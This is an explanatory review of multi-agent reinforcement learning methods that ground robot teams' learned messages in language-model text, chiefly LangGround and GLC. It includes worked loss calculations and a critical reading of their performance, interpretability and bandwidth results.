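# Language models as sources of messages, initial policies and rewards for learning robot teams

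## Background: learning to act and communicate as a team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents, which may be robots or programs, by trial and error. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. It suits jobs in which no single machine can see or do enough, such as searching a damaged building or steering many cars through one junction.

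Such teams learn slowly, someone has to design the score carefully, and outsiders usually can't understand the messages that the agents develop among themselves. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to ease these problems with large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. A language model can write example messages for the agents to imitate or a first draft of their behaviour. It usually does this before or during training, and small neural networks then run the team without it.

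### A search on a grid

*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) uses a task called Predator Prey, in which three predators search a 5 by 5 grid for one stationary prey. At each step, a predator can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The run ends when all three have reached the prey or time is up. At "vision 1", a predator sees the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. At "vision 0", it sees only its own cell, so it has to step on the prey to find it.

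An agent's observation is what it sees at one step, and its policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. The reward is the score for a single step. Singh and colleagues gave each predator −0.05 points for every step before it reached the prey. In the cooperative version, a predator that had reached the prey then received 0.05 points per step for each predator on the prey's cell. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. A predator that takes eight steps to reach the prey has a running total of −0.40 by then. The task is partially observable because no predator sees the whole board, which is why messages are useful. With three predators on the small board, Singh and colleagues found that teams averaged 8.9 steps with communication and about 16.5 without it. With five predators on a 10 by 10 board, the averages were 13.0 and 28.1.

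Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, used Predator Prey, limited to 20 steps, and a harder task, a simulated Urban Search and Rescue mission. In the rescue mission, three agents look for five bombs in five connected rooms. Two bombs need one wire cut, two need two and one needs three, in a fixed order of colours that an agent learns only by inspecting the bomb. There are three colours of cutter and each agent carries two, so no agent alone can defuse a bomb that needs all three. The team earns 10 points per cut on each bomb it defuses, up to a maximum of 90, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. Agents in Predator Prey need only report what they see, but in the rescue mission they also have to announce where they are going and ask for tools they lack.

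### The decision problem in symbols

Researchers write cooperative tasks of this kind as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by nine ingredients, given here with Ω for the observation sets:

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the grid search |
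|---|---|---|
| I | The agents | Three predators |
| S | The possible states of the world | Every placement of predators and prey |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Four moves, or staying put |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | The probability that joint action **a** turns state s into s′ | How moves change positions |
| R(s, **a**) | The reward that the whole team shares | A cost for each step before arrival |
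| Ωᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | Views of the nearby cells |
| O(**a**, s′, **o**) | The probability of joint observation **o** after **a** leads to s′ | What each predator sees after moving |
| H | The horizon, or number of steps | 20 |
| γ | The discount on later rewards, from 0 to 1 | 1 if late rewards count in full |

Agent i never observes s itself. It has only its history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. Memory matters: a searcher that reacted only to its present view would keep walking back over cells it had already found empty. The team wants the set of policies that maximises the expected return,

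E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) ].

Li and colleagues model communication by adding a set of messages C. At each step an agent chooses an action and a message together, and its teammates receive the message one step later.

The number of possible policies grows very quickly. By Amato's counting method, a simple predator with five actions and two observations, "prey here" and "no prey here", can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories over three steps, and so has 5⁷ = 78,125 deterministic policies. Three such predators have about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, and a fourth step raises that to about 2.8 × 10³¹. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which means in effect that the work grows doubly exponentially. Practical methods sample the space and settle for a policy that does well, so a sensible starting point helps a great deal.

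### Actors, critics and centralised training

The network that carries out an agent's policy is called the actor. One old and simple way to train it, REINFORCE, is to play a run and then adjust the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed. The signal is noisy, since a good move in an unlucky run looks like a bad one. Many methods therefore add a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return V from the current situation. After each step, training compares the outcome with the estimate:

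δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose the critic's estimate is −0.60. The predator moves and incurs its 0.05 penalty, and the estimate rises to −0.35. With γ = 1, δ is −0.05 − 0.35 + 0.60 = +0.20. The move turned out better than estimated, so training makes it more likely.

Teams bring two further difficulties. To each agent, the others are part of the environment, which keeps changing as they learn. A shared reward also doesn't show which agent's actions produced it, a problem known as credit assignment. One remedy is to treat the team as a single agent with one controller, but three predators then have 5³ = 125 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. The most common approach, according to Amato, is centralised training with decentralised execution. While the team trains in a simulator, the critic can use the full board and every agent's actions. After training, the critic is no longer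 needed, and each actor uses only its own observations and any messages it receives. The term also covers looser arrangements, such as giving all agents the same network weights during training, as Li and colleagues did.

### Messages that agents invent

An engineer can define a team's messages and their meanings by hand. In emergent communication, the agents start with only a channel, and their messages acquire meaning during training because they help the agents earn reward.

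Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built an influential early version called CommNet. Each agent's network holds a hidden vector h, a list of numbers that summarises what it has seen. Among J agents, agent j receives the average of the others' vectors:

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) Σₖ≠ⱼ hₖ

Because averaging is differentiable, training can pass the error in a listener's action back through the message to adjust the speaker's network. In a simulated traffic junction where each car saw only the 3 by 3 cells around it, collisions occurred in 9.4% of runs without communication and 1.6% with CommNet, using the same type of network. With no vision, the CommNet cars still avoided collisions in about 90% of runs.

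IC3Net, by Singh and colleagues, puts a gate in front of each hidden vector, which is a learned yes-or-no choice about whether to transmit. It also rewards each agent individually, whereas CommNet gives every agent the team's reward. On a 20 by 20 board with ten predators, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps on average and CommNet needed 76.5. The gate contributed little to this improvement, because a version with individual rewards and the gate permanently open needed 50.2. The gate does let agents stay silent, which helps when they compete. Both designs have lasted, and *When to Communicate* (2026) still starts from IC3Net's gate.

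This kind of training does not tie messages to meanings that an outsider would recognise. If speakers and listeners both swapped the signals for "prey in the corner" and "nothing here", the team would earn the same reward. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could understand such messages, using a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. When the pair had learned together from reward alone, the listener was right 98% of the time, but people who read the same messages were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

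Often agents develop no code at all. Early in training the messages are noise, so listeners do best to ignore them, and speakers then gain nothing by making them informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method that later work calls aeComm, which does not rely on reward alone to make messages informative. A speaker compresses its observation into a message, and a decoder tries to rebuild the encoded observation φ from that message. Training reduces the squared error ‖φ − φ̂‖² alongside the usual policy loss, so messages carry information about the scene from early on. In a game where two agents had to tell each other which image they saw, agents that learned messages from reward alone stayed close to random guessing, while agents trained with aeComm did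 much better. However, the messages are still a private code, made of vectors rather than sentences, and different agents may encode the same thing differently.

### Human language and the problem of drift

An alternative is to start with human language and teach the agents how to use it through reward. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this in the picture game with a network trained on human captions. People who read its captions picked the right scene 78% of the time. Reward training then raised the accuracy of the listener that learned alongside the network from 77% to 82%, but lowered people's accuracy to 62%. This movement away from human usage is called language drift.

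Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three forms of drift. In structural drift, the grammar decays; one of their speakers ended up repeating the word "camping". Semantic drift changes what words refer to, as when "tree" came to mean the ground. Pragmatic drift is harder to spot because the sentence stays fluent and true. In one test, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which fitted both pictures. The human reader had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly because it and the speaker had settled on some meaning beyond the words' ordinary sense.

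A penalty for straying from the original captioning model brought human accuracy back only to 69%. Freezing that model and using reward to train the speaker to choose among 20 of its captions worked better, and the best version reached 86% with people. But this training only affects which caption is chosen, so the speaker has nothing useful to send if none of the 20 suits the task.

The order of training also matters. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared agents that either imitated examples of a target language before practising together, or invented their own code before receiving the examples. Starting with imitation required fewer examples. In a small test case, agents that invented a code and then had some of its words corrected ended up with several words for the same thing and no longer solved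 the task. When Lowe and colleagues alternated imitation and practice on English captions, most rounds of practice lowered performance in English, and the next round of imitation raised it again.

These experiments could use large collections of picture captions written by people. There is no comparable archive of people reporting grid cells to fellow searchers, and reinforcement learning needs more examples than anyone could reasonably collect by hand. Text from a language model can supply the missing examples.

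### Teammates who have never met

Readable messages matter most when a team takes in a stranger. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that works well with teammates it has not met, on tasks to which all of them can contribute, a problem they called ad hoc teamwork. Their example is a set of rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different countries, with different makers and no common code. They proposed testing a candidate agent by putting it in place of a randomly chosen member of a competent team, recording the score, and repeating this with many teams and tasks. An agent that has practised only with its own training partners may score well with them but poorly on this test. Human partners make teamwork harder still, because behaviour learned without human data is less likely to fit how people perceive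 and think, as Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*.

### Comparing a message with a sentence

To pull an agent's message toward human language, a training program needs a number for how close the two are. An embedding makes this possible. It is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a network that places texts of similar meaning near one another. If the agent's message is a list of the same length, the program can compare the two by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

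cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Length doesn't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the formula is the same.

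### What a language model can supply, and when

A language model can write the messages that agents learn to imitate, as in LangGround, by Li and colleagues. It can also write code that decides what each agent should send. Other researchers use it to produce a rough initial policy or the reward function, the rule that scores the agents. It can also join the team as a practice partner or as a stand-in for a human.

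Delay and cost are the most obvious objections to the seemingly simpler approach of putting a language model on every robot and asking it for each move. Li and colleagues trained their vision 0 team of three agents for 10 million steps, or 30 million decisions, in about four hours on one 14-core computer. If a language model made those decisions one at a time, taking one second for each, the same training would take almost a year. A robot in the field needs far fewer decisions, but it may need each within a fraction of a second, perhaps without a network connection.

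A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so Li and colleagues set their model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Consistent answers can still be poor. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point to growing evidence that language models make arbitrary decisions in novel situations. They use one only to suggest upcoming tasks, and a separate reasoning program checks its suggestions before the agent acts.

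Agents that communicate in fluent language can still interpret the same message differently. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models of that year on small mazes. Nearly all did worse when two copies each had half of the map than when one copy had both halves. In one failed run, a copy gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row.

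## Training agents' messages to match text written by a language model

LangGround uses a language model only to prepare examples. Li and colleagues first had teams of GPT-4 agents play Predator Prey and the rescue mission, and saved the messages they sent each other. They then trained small networks on the same tasks, with an added penalty for sending messages unlike GPT-4's. After training, a simple lookup turns each message into an English sentence.

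### Collecting the examples

A simulator represents its state as arrays of numbers, so Li and colleagues wrote a rule-based text interface for each task. The interface fits facts such as the round number, the team's score and the visible objects into sentence templates, then adds the teammates' latest messages. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with one action and one message to the team, and the interface finds the action by searching the reply for keywords. If the action is impossible, the interface returns an error. In one example, an agent in Room 3 chose to move to Room 5 and told its team it was going there to help with a bomb. The two rooms are not adjacent, so the interface rejected the move and suggested a detour.

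The prompt for the rescue mission describes the map, the tools, the scoring and the reply format. It gives no advice on how to coordinate or what to report, because Li and colleagues wanted a method that would work on other tasks without much prompt writing. The style of the messages therefore comes from GPT-4. In one exchange from the rescue mission, an agent announced that it was inspecting a bomb and sent each of its two teammates to a different room. In Predator Prey, one stored message reads "moving down from (0, 3)".

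Dataset D stores each message with the observation and action that accompanied it. It includes the action because agents often announce their moves, so an agent going down from (0, 3) needs a different message from one going left. D holds 2,493 records for Predator Prey at vision 1, 1,893 at vision 0 and 2,550 for the rescue mission. The rescue records come from 50 runs, an average of 17 steps per agent per run. At one second per reply, GPT-4 would take about 43 minutes to produce all 2,550 rescue messages.

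A separate OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, then converts every stored message into an embedding of 256 numbers, the same length as the learning agents' messages.

### How an agent produces a message

The learning agents' design closely follows IC3Net, including its gate and its averaging of the team's messages. An LSTM, a network that keeps a memory between steps, produces the hidden state h, which the agent uses to choose its action. A single layer of weights turns h into the message c.

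Because the message and the action both depend on h, training that changes the messages also changes the information the agent uses to choose its actions. The average of two sentence embeddings need not lie near the embedding of any sensible sentence, so an observer who wants to know what one agent reported has to read its vector before the network averages it with the others.

### The added loss

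At each training step, the program looks up the agent's observation o and action a in D and retrieves the embedding of a message that GPT-4 wrote in that situation, D(o, a). The added loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this embedding and the agent's own message, summed over agents i and steps t:

L_sup = Σₜ Σᵢ [ 1 − cos(cₜⁱ, D(oₜⁱ, aₜⁱ)) ]

The total loss adds this to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, with a weight λ:

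L = L_RL + λ L_sup

Suppose messages had three numbers instead of 256, and there were only one step. The first agent sends (1, 2, 2), and the stored embedding is (2, 1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, and the loss is 0.11. The second agent sends (2, 1, 2), but its stored embedding is (1, 2, −2). The sum is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the loss is 1. The third agent's situation is not in D, so it adds nothing, and L_sup is 1.11. If L_RL is 0.50, the total loss is 1.61 with λ = 1, the value Li and colleagues used in Predator Prey, and 11.61 with λ = 10, their value for the rescue mission.

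To reduce the first agent's loss, training should raise the first number of its message, lower the second and raise the third slightly. A small step in the best direction gives about (1.12, 1.91, 2.02) and raises the similarity from 0.89 to 0.91. Training can change the message only by adjusting the network's weights, so messages sent in similar situations shift too.

Li and colleagues varied λ and found that agents did not learn the task well when it was too high, and sent messages that did not match the text when it was too low.

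The agent's messages may be unable to match GPT-4's text perfectly. GPT-4's reply depends partly on what its teammates have just written, so the same observation and action can go with several different sentences. The loss then pulls the agent's message toward an average of their embeddings. If two equally common embeddings are 60 degrees apart, the best message lies halfway between them and has a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to each.

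### Situations missing from the data

When D has no record of an observation and action, Li and colleagues set D(o, a) to a vector of zeros. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both vectors, and a zero vector has length 0, so the formula as written gives 0/0, which is undefined. Li and colleagues don't explain in the main text or the appendix how their training program handles this.

The natural solution is to mask the term by leaving it out of the sum, as in the example above. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this explicitly in its version of the loss, which it multiplies by 1 when the data contain the pair and by 0 when they don't. Some numerical software instead avoids dividing by zero by setting a tiny minimum for the denominator. The similarity is then 0 and the loss is 1, whatever the agent sends. Because this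 only adds a constant to the total, the agents learn exactly as they would with a mask.

In either case, when an agent is in a situation that GPT-4 never encountered, only reward directly shapes its message. The message will resemble English only if the network generalizes from similar situations.

### Turning vectors back into sentences

To translate a message, a program compares its vector with every embedding in D and returns the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity. The embedding model can also turn a sentence from a person or a language model into a vector that the agents can receive. The agents compose their messages without a language model, but they need the embedding model whenever a teammate writes to them in English.

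This lookup can return only sentences already in the dataset D. If no GPT-4 agent ever reported a blocked doorway, no vector can be translated as "the doorway is blocked", even if the agents have learned to signal it clearly. The procedure Li and colleagues describe also has no minimum similarity, so it returns a sentence even when no sentence in D closely matches the vector.

The restriction matters little on a small grid. If an observation at vision 0 consists of the agent's cell and whether the prey is there, the 5 by 5 board has 25 × 2 = 50 observations and, with five actions, 250 observation-action combinations. D has 1,893 records for that task. A 10 by 10 board has 1,000 combinations, and a robot in a real building would keep meeting situations that match no record exactly.

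Every translation is fluent, so a wrong detail is harder to notice than a missing sentence. Sentences that differ only in a coordinate are likely to have similar embeddings, and one sample translation in Li and colleagues' paper places a prey at (1, 0) when it is at (1, 1). The stored sentence may also contain information that the agent's vector doesn't. For example, a message whose closest match is "I am moving to Room 5 to help Charlie" might encode the room but nothing about Charlie. GPT-4 expressed that intention in an earlier run, and the lookup doesn't show which parts of it the learning agent conveyed.

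### Effects on learning the task

Li and colleagues compared LangGround with five alternatives. IC3Net is almost the same system as LangGround but lacks the language loss, and aeComm trains messages to preserve what the agent observed. VQ-VIB and protoComm restrict agents to 58 discrete symbols whose positions in a learned space carry meaning. In noComm, agents send no messages. All the methods used the same basic architecture, and Li and colleagues trained each three times from different random starting points. They measured how many steps a team took to finish, where fewer is better.

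In Predator Prey at vision 1, LangGround's final performance was about equal to that of IC3Net and aeComm and better than that of the other methods. At vision 0, where communication matters more, it did about as well as aeComm and better than the rest, including IC3Net. On a 10 by 10 board at vision 1, it beat IC3Net and noComm. Its clearest success was in the rescue mission, where it needed fewer steps than every alternative after the same amount of training and its results varied much less between runs.

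These results are better evidence that the language loss did no harm in these tasks than that it brought a general improvement. Three runs give only a rough idea of how much a method's results vary. Because training stopped at 10 million steps, the agents trained with LangGround in the rescue task may have learned a better strategy, or they may have learned an equally good one sooner. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues favour the second explanation, describing final performance as on par with the best existing methods and learning as faster in complicated tasks.

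Li and colleagues also removed the gate, so agents transmitted at every step. This hurt LangGround more than IC3Net. They take this as a sign that the language loss influences when agents communicate as well as what they send.

### Why imitation may have helped

Adding a second loss usually interferes with training the same network on reward. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training messages to reconstruct observations, as well as on reward, made teams worse at the task. They attribute their different result to the source of the examples. GPT-4's messages came from agents that played the task competently, so they think the loss also guides the learners' actions, by encouraging behaviour cloning (copying an expert's actions) and by giving the network a more meaningful representation of what it observes.

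The formula supports the second part of this explanation more directly than the first. The lookup takes the action the agent has already chosen and finds the matching message. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can pass an error back through the message but not through the lookup, so the loss never directly raises the probability of GPT-4's action. The loss can affect behaviour only through the shared hidden state, h. To produce a message close to "moving down from (0, 3)", the network must encode the agent's position and intended move in h, and that information is also useful for choosing moves.

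GPT-4's own performance is consistent with this explanation. Teams of only GPT-4 agents finished the rescue mission in 15.9 steps on average, compared with the 22.0 that Li and colleagues report for trained LangGround teams. In Predator Prey the GPT-4 teams were slower, taking 6.8 steps against LangGround's 4.3 at vision 1 and 11.6 against 10.9 at vision 0. The language loss therefore helped most in the task where GPT-4 teams were faster than the trained teams. But this comparison covers only two tasks, which differ in many other ways. A more direct test would train one team on GPT-4's actions without its messages, and another on accurate messages from a poor player.

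There is also evidence that learning to describe a scene can help even without an expert to copy. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to produce short descriptions of what they saw, using examples from a fixed set of rules. In a predator–prey task where neither group sent messages, agents that learned to do this did better than agents that learned no language. Since the examples contained no expert actions, the benefit must have come from what the network learned about its observations.

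### How close the messages are to GPT-4's text

Li and colleagues measured the match in two ways over 100 test runs. They calculated the cosine similarity between each agent's vector and the embedding of GPT-4's message for the same situation. They also translated the vector into a sentence by lookup and compared it with GPT-4's message using the BLEU score.

| Task | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
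| Predator Prey, vision 1 | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| Predator Prey, vision 0 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.12 |
| Urban Search and Rescue | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |

BLEU, a metric from machine translation research, counts how many of a sentence's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference sentence, and penalises sentences that are too short. A score of 1 means an exact match. The usual version counts sequences of up to four words, but single words and pairs are enough to show how it works.

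If the reference is "moving down from (0, 3)" and the coordinates count as one word, the sentence "moving up from (0, 3)" shares three of its four words and one of its three pairs of adjacent words with the reference, so it scores √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.50. "Heading south from (0, 3)" shares two words and one pair, so it scores √(2/4 × 1/3) = 0.41. The sentence with the wrong direction therefore scores higher than the correct paraphrase.

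The cosine scores also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues label both sets of numbers as gains over methods without language training, but they did not calculate scores for those methods because they expected them to be no better than chance. Beating chance is weak evidence that messages are informative. Messages from one small task all concern the same few things, so their embeddings probably point in broadly similar directions. An agent that always sent the average of those embeddings might score well above 0 while conveying nothing. A comparison with such an agent would show how much of the 0.8 score reflects the agent's current situation.

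Other measurements do suggest that the messages vary with the situation. When Li and colleagues plotted the message vectors from the vision 0 task in two dimensions, they found clusters. One contained messages from agents at (0, 3) that could not see the prey, and its nearest stored sentence was "moving down from (0, 3)". They also calculated topographic similarity, which is high when agents in nearby places send similar messages and agents far apart send different ones. LangGround scored 0.67, IC3Net 0.54, aeComm 0.37 and protoComm 0.35. IC3Net uses no language, so a good part of this pattern seems to arise from learning the task.

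Li and colleagues argue that messages can be widely understandable in easy tasks but are shaped more by reward in harder ones. The scores in the table support this only weakly. Cosine similarity is 0.03 lower in the rescue mission than in the easiest task, with a spread of 0.12, and the rescue team had ten times the weight on its language loss.

Both scores measure how close the messages are to GPT-4's text, not whether people understand them. Unlike Lazaridou and colleagues, Li and colleagues ran no study with human participants. They used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a human teammate. In both versions of Predator Prey, these mixed teams took fewer steps when the other agents had language training than when they didn't. But GPT-4 comes from the same family of models that wrote the examples, and a rescue worker reading the translations under time pressure might do better or worse.

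### Tests by other researchers and later work

Toquebiau and colleagues built their own version of LangGround as a baseline for their language-augmented agents. It keeps the central idea of training a continuous message to lie close to the embedding of a description, but changes most other parts of the method. Their messages have four numbers instead of 256. Hand-written rules generate the descriptions, such as "Prey North", which cover only what an agent sees, not what it is about to do. The target embeddings come from an encoder they trained beforehand. Their study therefore tests LangGround's loss more than the whole method.

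They trained each method seven times on five tasks, including two versions of predator–prey. The LangGround-style agents generally did better than the other agents that developed their own messages, such as those trained on reward alone or with an autoencoder. The exception was Coordinated Placement, in which two agents must find and stand on landmarks of the same colour while each sees only the colour of its own cell. On this task, the LangGround-style agents did about as badly as agents that could not communicate, while agents trained on reward alone did much better, close to the level of the language-augmented agents.

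Small message size can't fully explain this failure, since the agents trained only on reward sent just two numbers. Toquebiau and colleagues point out that the task requires precise information. Training messages to match the embeddings may have blurred distinctions that the reward-only agents could make sharply. If so, Li and colleagues' finding that language training does not harm performance depends on the task, and perhaps on how well the embedding separates the facts the team needs.

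The LangGround-style messages were also poorly organised by meaning. Toquebiau and colleagues grouped the vectors from one predator–prey task by the description that applied to each, then calculated a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each point is much closer to its own group than to any other. The LangGround-style messages scored 0.06, so their groups overlapped heavily, while the corresponding vectors in the language-augmented agents scored 0.59. The language-augmented agents learn to generate the words themselves, so they have to keep "South" and "South East" distinct. Because each message had only four numbers, though, the low score may be weak evidence about LangGround at its original size.

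Du and colleagues ran LangGround's released code as a baseline on the two original tasks and reported better results for their own method, which compresses messages into discrete symbols.

Li and colleagues end their paper with a plan to query a language model during training instead of using a fixed dataset. This would fill gaps in the data as the agents encountered them, and might capture beliefs and requests that depend on the conversation so far. It would also bring back some of the delay and expense that the fixed dataset avoids. The first author, Huao Li, completed a doctoral thesis on human-agent teamwork in July 2025. Li's 2025 publication list includes a paper on adapting to new partners by learning to represent their strategies, but no direct successor to LangGround.

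## Compressed symbols and small taught languages

Each LangGround agent sends 256 numbers at every step. The language loss barely separates sentences with similar embeddings, even when they name different cells. Later methods use smaller, more distinct messages. Du and colleagues compress each message to 32 bits and still tie it to text generated by GPT-4. Toquebiau and colleagues use no language model and teach their agents a language of six to eleven words.

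### From an observation to 32 bits

Du and colleagues call their method GLC, for grounding language and contrastive learning. A small network first turns an agent's observation into a feature vector h of 128 numbers. An autoencoder, which aeComm also uses, then compresses h into a short string of discrete symbols c, and its decoder is trained to rebuild h from c. Teammates receive the symbols one step later. LangGround averages the team's messages, but GLC concatenates them before processing, so each teammate's message stays separate.

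Discrete symbols are hard to train because rounding hides small changes in the encoder's output. If the encoder computes 0.70, the agent sends 1, and it would also send 1 for 0.71. A small change in the weights therefore doesn't change the message, and the gradient is zero. GLC uses a straight-through estimator to solve this. The agent sends the rounded value, but backpropagation treats the rounding step as if it had left the value unchanged.

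Another network, φ, maps the symbols to a vector m of 256 numbers, and training pulls m toward the embedding of GPT-4's message for the same observation and action. The agents never transmit m. To read a message, an observer needs the 32 bits, φ and the stored sentences, and finds the nearest sentence as in LangGround, with the same limits.

### Four losses and a schedule

The total loss has four parts:

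L = L_policy + λ_A L_align + λ_R L_recon + λ_C L_contra

L_policy is the reinforcement learning loss. L_align is LangGround's language loss applied to m, with missing examples left out. L_recon is the autoencoder's squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

L_contra is a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of messages together and pushes others apart. Its purpose is to make all agents use the symbols alike. For each message m, training picks out the messages m⁺ that teammates sent within five steps of it in the same run, and averages this quantity over them:

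−log [ exp(m · m⁺ / ρ) / Σ_z exp(m · m_z / ρ) ]

The sum in the denominator covers every other message in the training batch, including those from other runs. All vectors have length 1, and ρ is 0.1. Suppose the batch holds only two other messages, one from a teammate with similarity 0.8 and one from a different run with similarity 0.5. Then exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(5) about 148, so the fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If both similarities were 0.8, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

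The contrastive loss seems to help when combined with the alignment and reconstruction losses. Without it, Predator Prey runs at vision 0 lengthened from 9.1 steps to 11.3. This benefit is not obvious, because teammates often see different things at the same moment and need to send different messages. A run at vision 1 lasts about five steps, so the window usually covers the whole run and the contrastive loss pulls together every message the team sends. That should favour facts all the agents share, such as where the prey is, over facts about one agent, such as its own position. The alignment and reconstruction losses counteract this by tying each message to its sender's observation.

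Du and colleagues keep λ_A and λ_C fixed during training, at 0.5 and 0.1 in Predator Prey and at 1 and 0.5 in the rescue mission. They steadily raise the reconstruction weight λ_R, from 0.01 to 0.1 in the vision 0 task, and call this strategy "explore then compress".

That name doesn't fit the loss very well. Reconstruction error falls when a message retains more information about the observation, so a rising weight pushes agents to retain more, while the message length stays at 32 bits throughout. A more natural reading is that reward and GPT-4's text shape the symbols early in training, and accuracy about the observation matters more later.

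### How much the messages cost to send

Du and colleagues calculated how many bits each agent would send in a run if it transmitted at every step. These are the figures for Predator Prey at vision 1:

| Method | Bits per step | Average steps | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4 | 129.6 |
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 144.0 |
| VQ-VIB | 58 | 7.2 | 417.6 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 43,417.6 |
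| IC3Net | 8,192 | 5.5 | 45,056.0 |

LangGround's 8,192 bits are 256 numbers of 32 bits each, and its total is about 300 times GLC's. Of the methods that communicate, aeComm has the lowest total, and it uses no language. aeComm also sends fewer bits than GLC at vision 0, in the rescue mission and on two larger boards. However, GLC's teams finish sooner than aeComm's and, unlike aeComm's, its messages have a translation.

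The comparison probably also overstates how much data LangGround needs to send. Rounding each number in a message to 8 bits would cut the message to a quarter of its size. If every agent carried a copy of the stored sentences, a sender could transmit only the index of the sentence nearest to its vector, and 11 bits can identify any of the 1,893 records that Li and colleagues collected for vision 0. That would discard any information in the vector that the sentence doesn't capture, so someone would have to test whether the team still performed well.

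VQ-VIB's total of 418 bits also looks high. Li and colleagues gave that method 58 symbols, and choosing one of 58 takes 6 bits. If Du and colleagues used the same number of symbols, the total would be about 43 bits.

GLC's 32-bit messages are long for such a small task. They allow about 4.3 billion distinct messages, but a predator at vision 0 has around 50 possible observations, which fit in 6 bits. An agent also sends the same number of bits whether it has found the prey or has nothing to report. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (2025) instead describes agents that learn to vary the precision of their messages, and therefore the bandwidth each one uses.

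### Where GLC's shorter runs come from

Du and colleagues compared the rising reconstruction weight with a fixed one at vision 0. The total fell from 307.8 bits (9.62 steps × 32) with the fixed weight to 278.7 (8.71 steps × 32) with the rising one, entirely because the agents finished about one step sooner. Du and colleagues took the lower total as evidence that the agents had learned a more compressed protocol, but both totals count 32 bits per step.

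However, the schedule greatly affects speed. The next table shows GLC's best average run lengths with fixed weights alongside those from the main comparison.

| Task | LangGround | GLC, fixed weights | GLC, main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey, vision 1 | 5.3 | 5.28 | 4.5 |
| Predator Prey, vision 0 | 10.8 | 9.62 | 8.7 |
| Urban Search and Rescue | 19.1 | 20.85 | 14.9 |

GLC with fixed weights only matched LangGround at vision 1 and was slower than LangGround in the rescue mission. If the schedule is the only difference between the last two columns, gradually raising one weight shortened the rescue mission by six steps. That effect is surprisingly large, and Du and colleagues report a direct test of the schedule only at vision 0.

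Other results in the same paper are a reason for caution. In the rescue mission, teams made up entirely of GLC agents took 14.9 steps in the efficiency comparison but 18.2 in a later test of teamwork, close to LangGround's 19.1. At vision 0, the paper reports 8.7, 9.1 and 7.6 steps in different experiments. Li and colleagues reported 4.3 steps for their LangGround teams at vision 1, slightly better than the 4.5 for GLC. A difference of less than one step between methods is hard to interpret when measurements of the same method vary by about as much.

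The two systems also differ in ways unrelated to symbols. GLC trains with an actor-critic method and keeps teammates' messages separate, while LangGround uses REINFORCE and averages them. Experiments that remove one part of GLC at a time avoid these differences. At vision 0, the full system took 9.1 steps, compared with 10.9 without GPT-4's text and 11.0 without the autoencoder. LangGround took 10.8 and aeComm 10.6, so GLC was no faster than the older methods when any one of its three added parts was missing.

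GLC's lead was clearer on larger grids. With eight predators and three prey on a 15 by 15 grid, GLC teams succeeded within 50 steps in 79% of runs, aeComm teams in 68% and LangGround teams in 58%. With ten predators and four prey on a 20 by 20 grid and a limit of 60 steps, the rates were 72%, 58% and 40%. At both sizes, aeComm's compact code, which doesn't use language, worked better than LangGround's long language-based vectors.

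### Checking the readability scores

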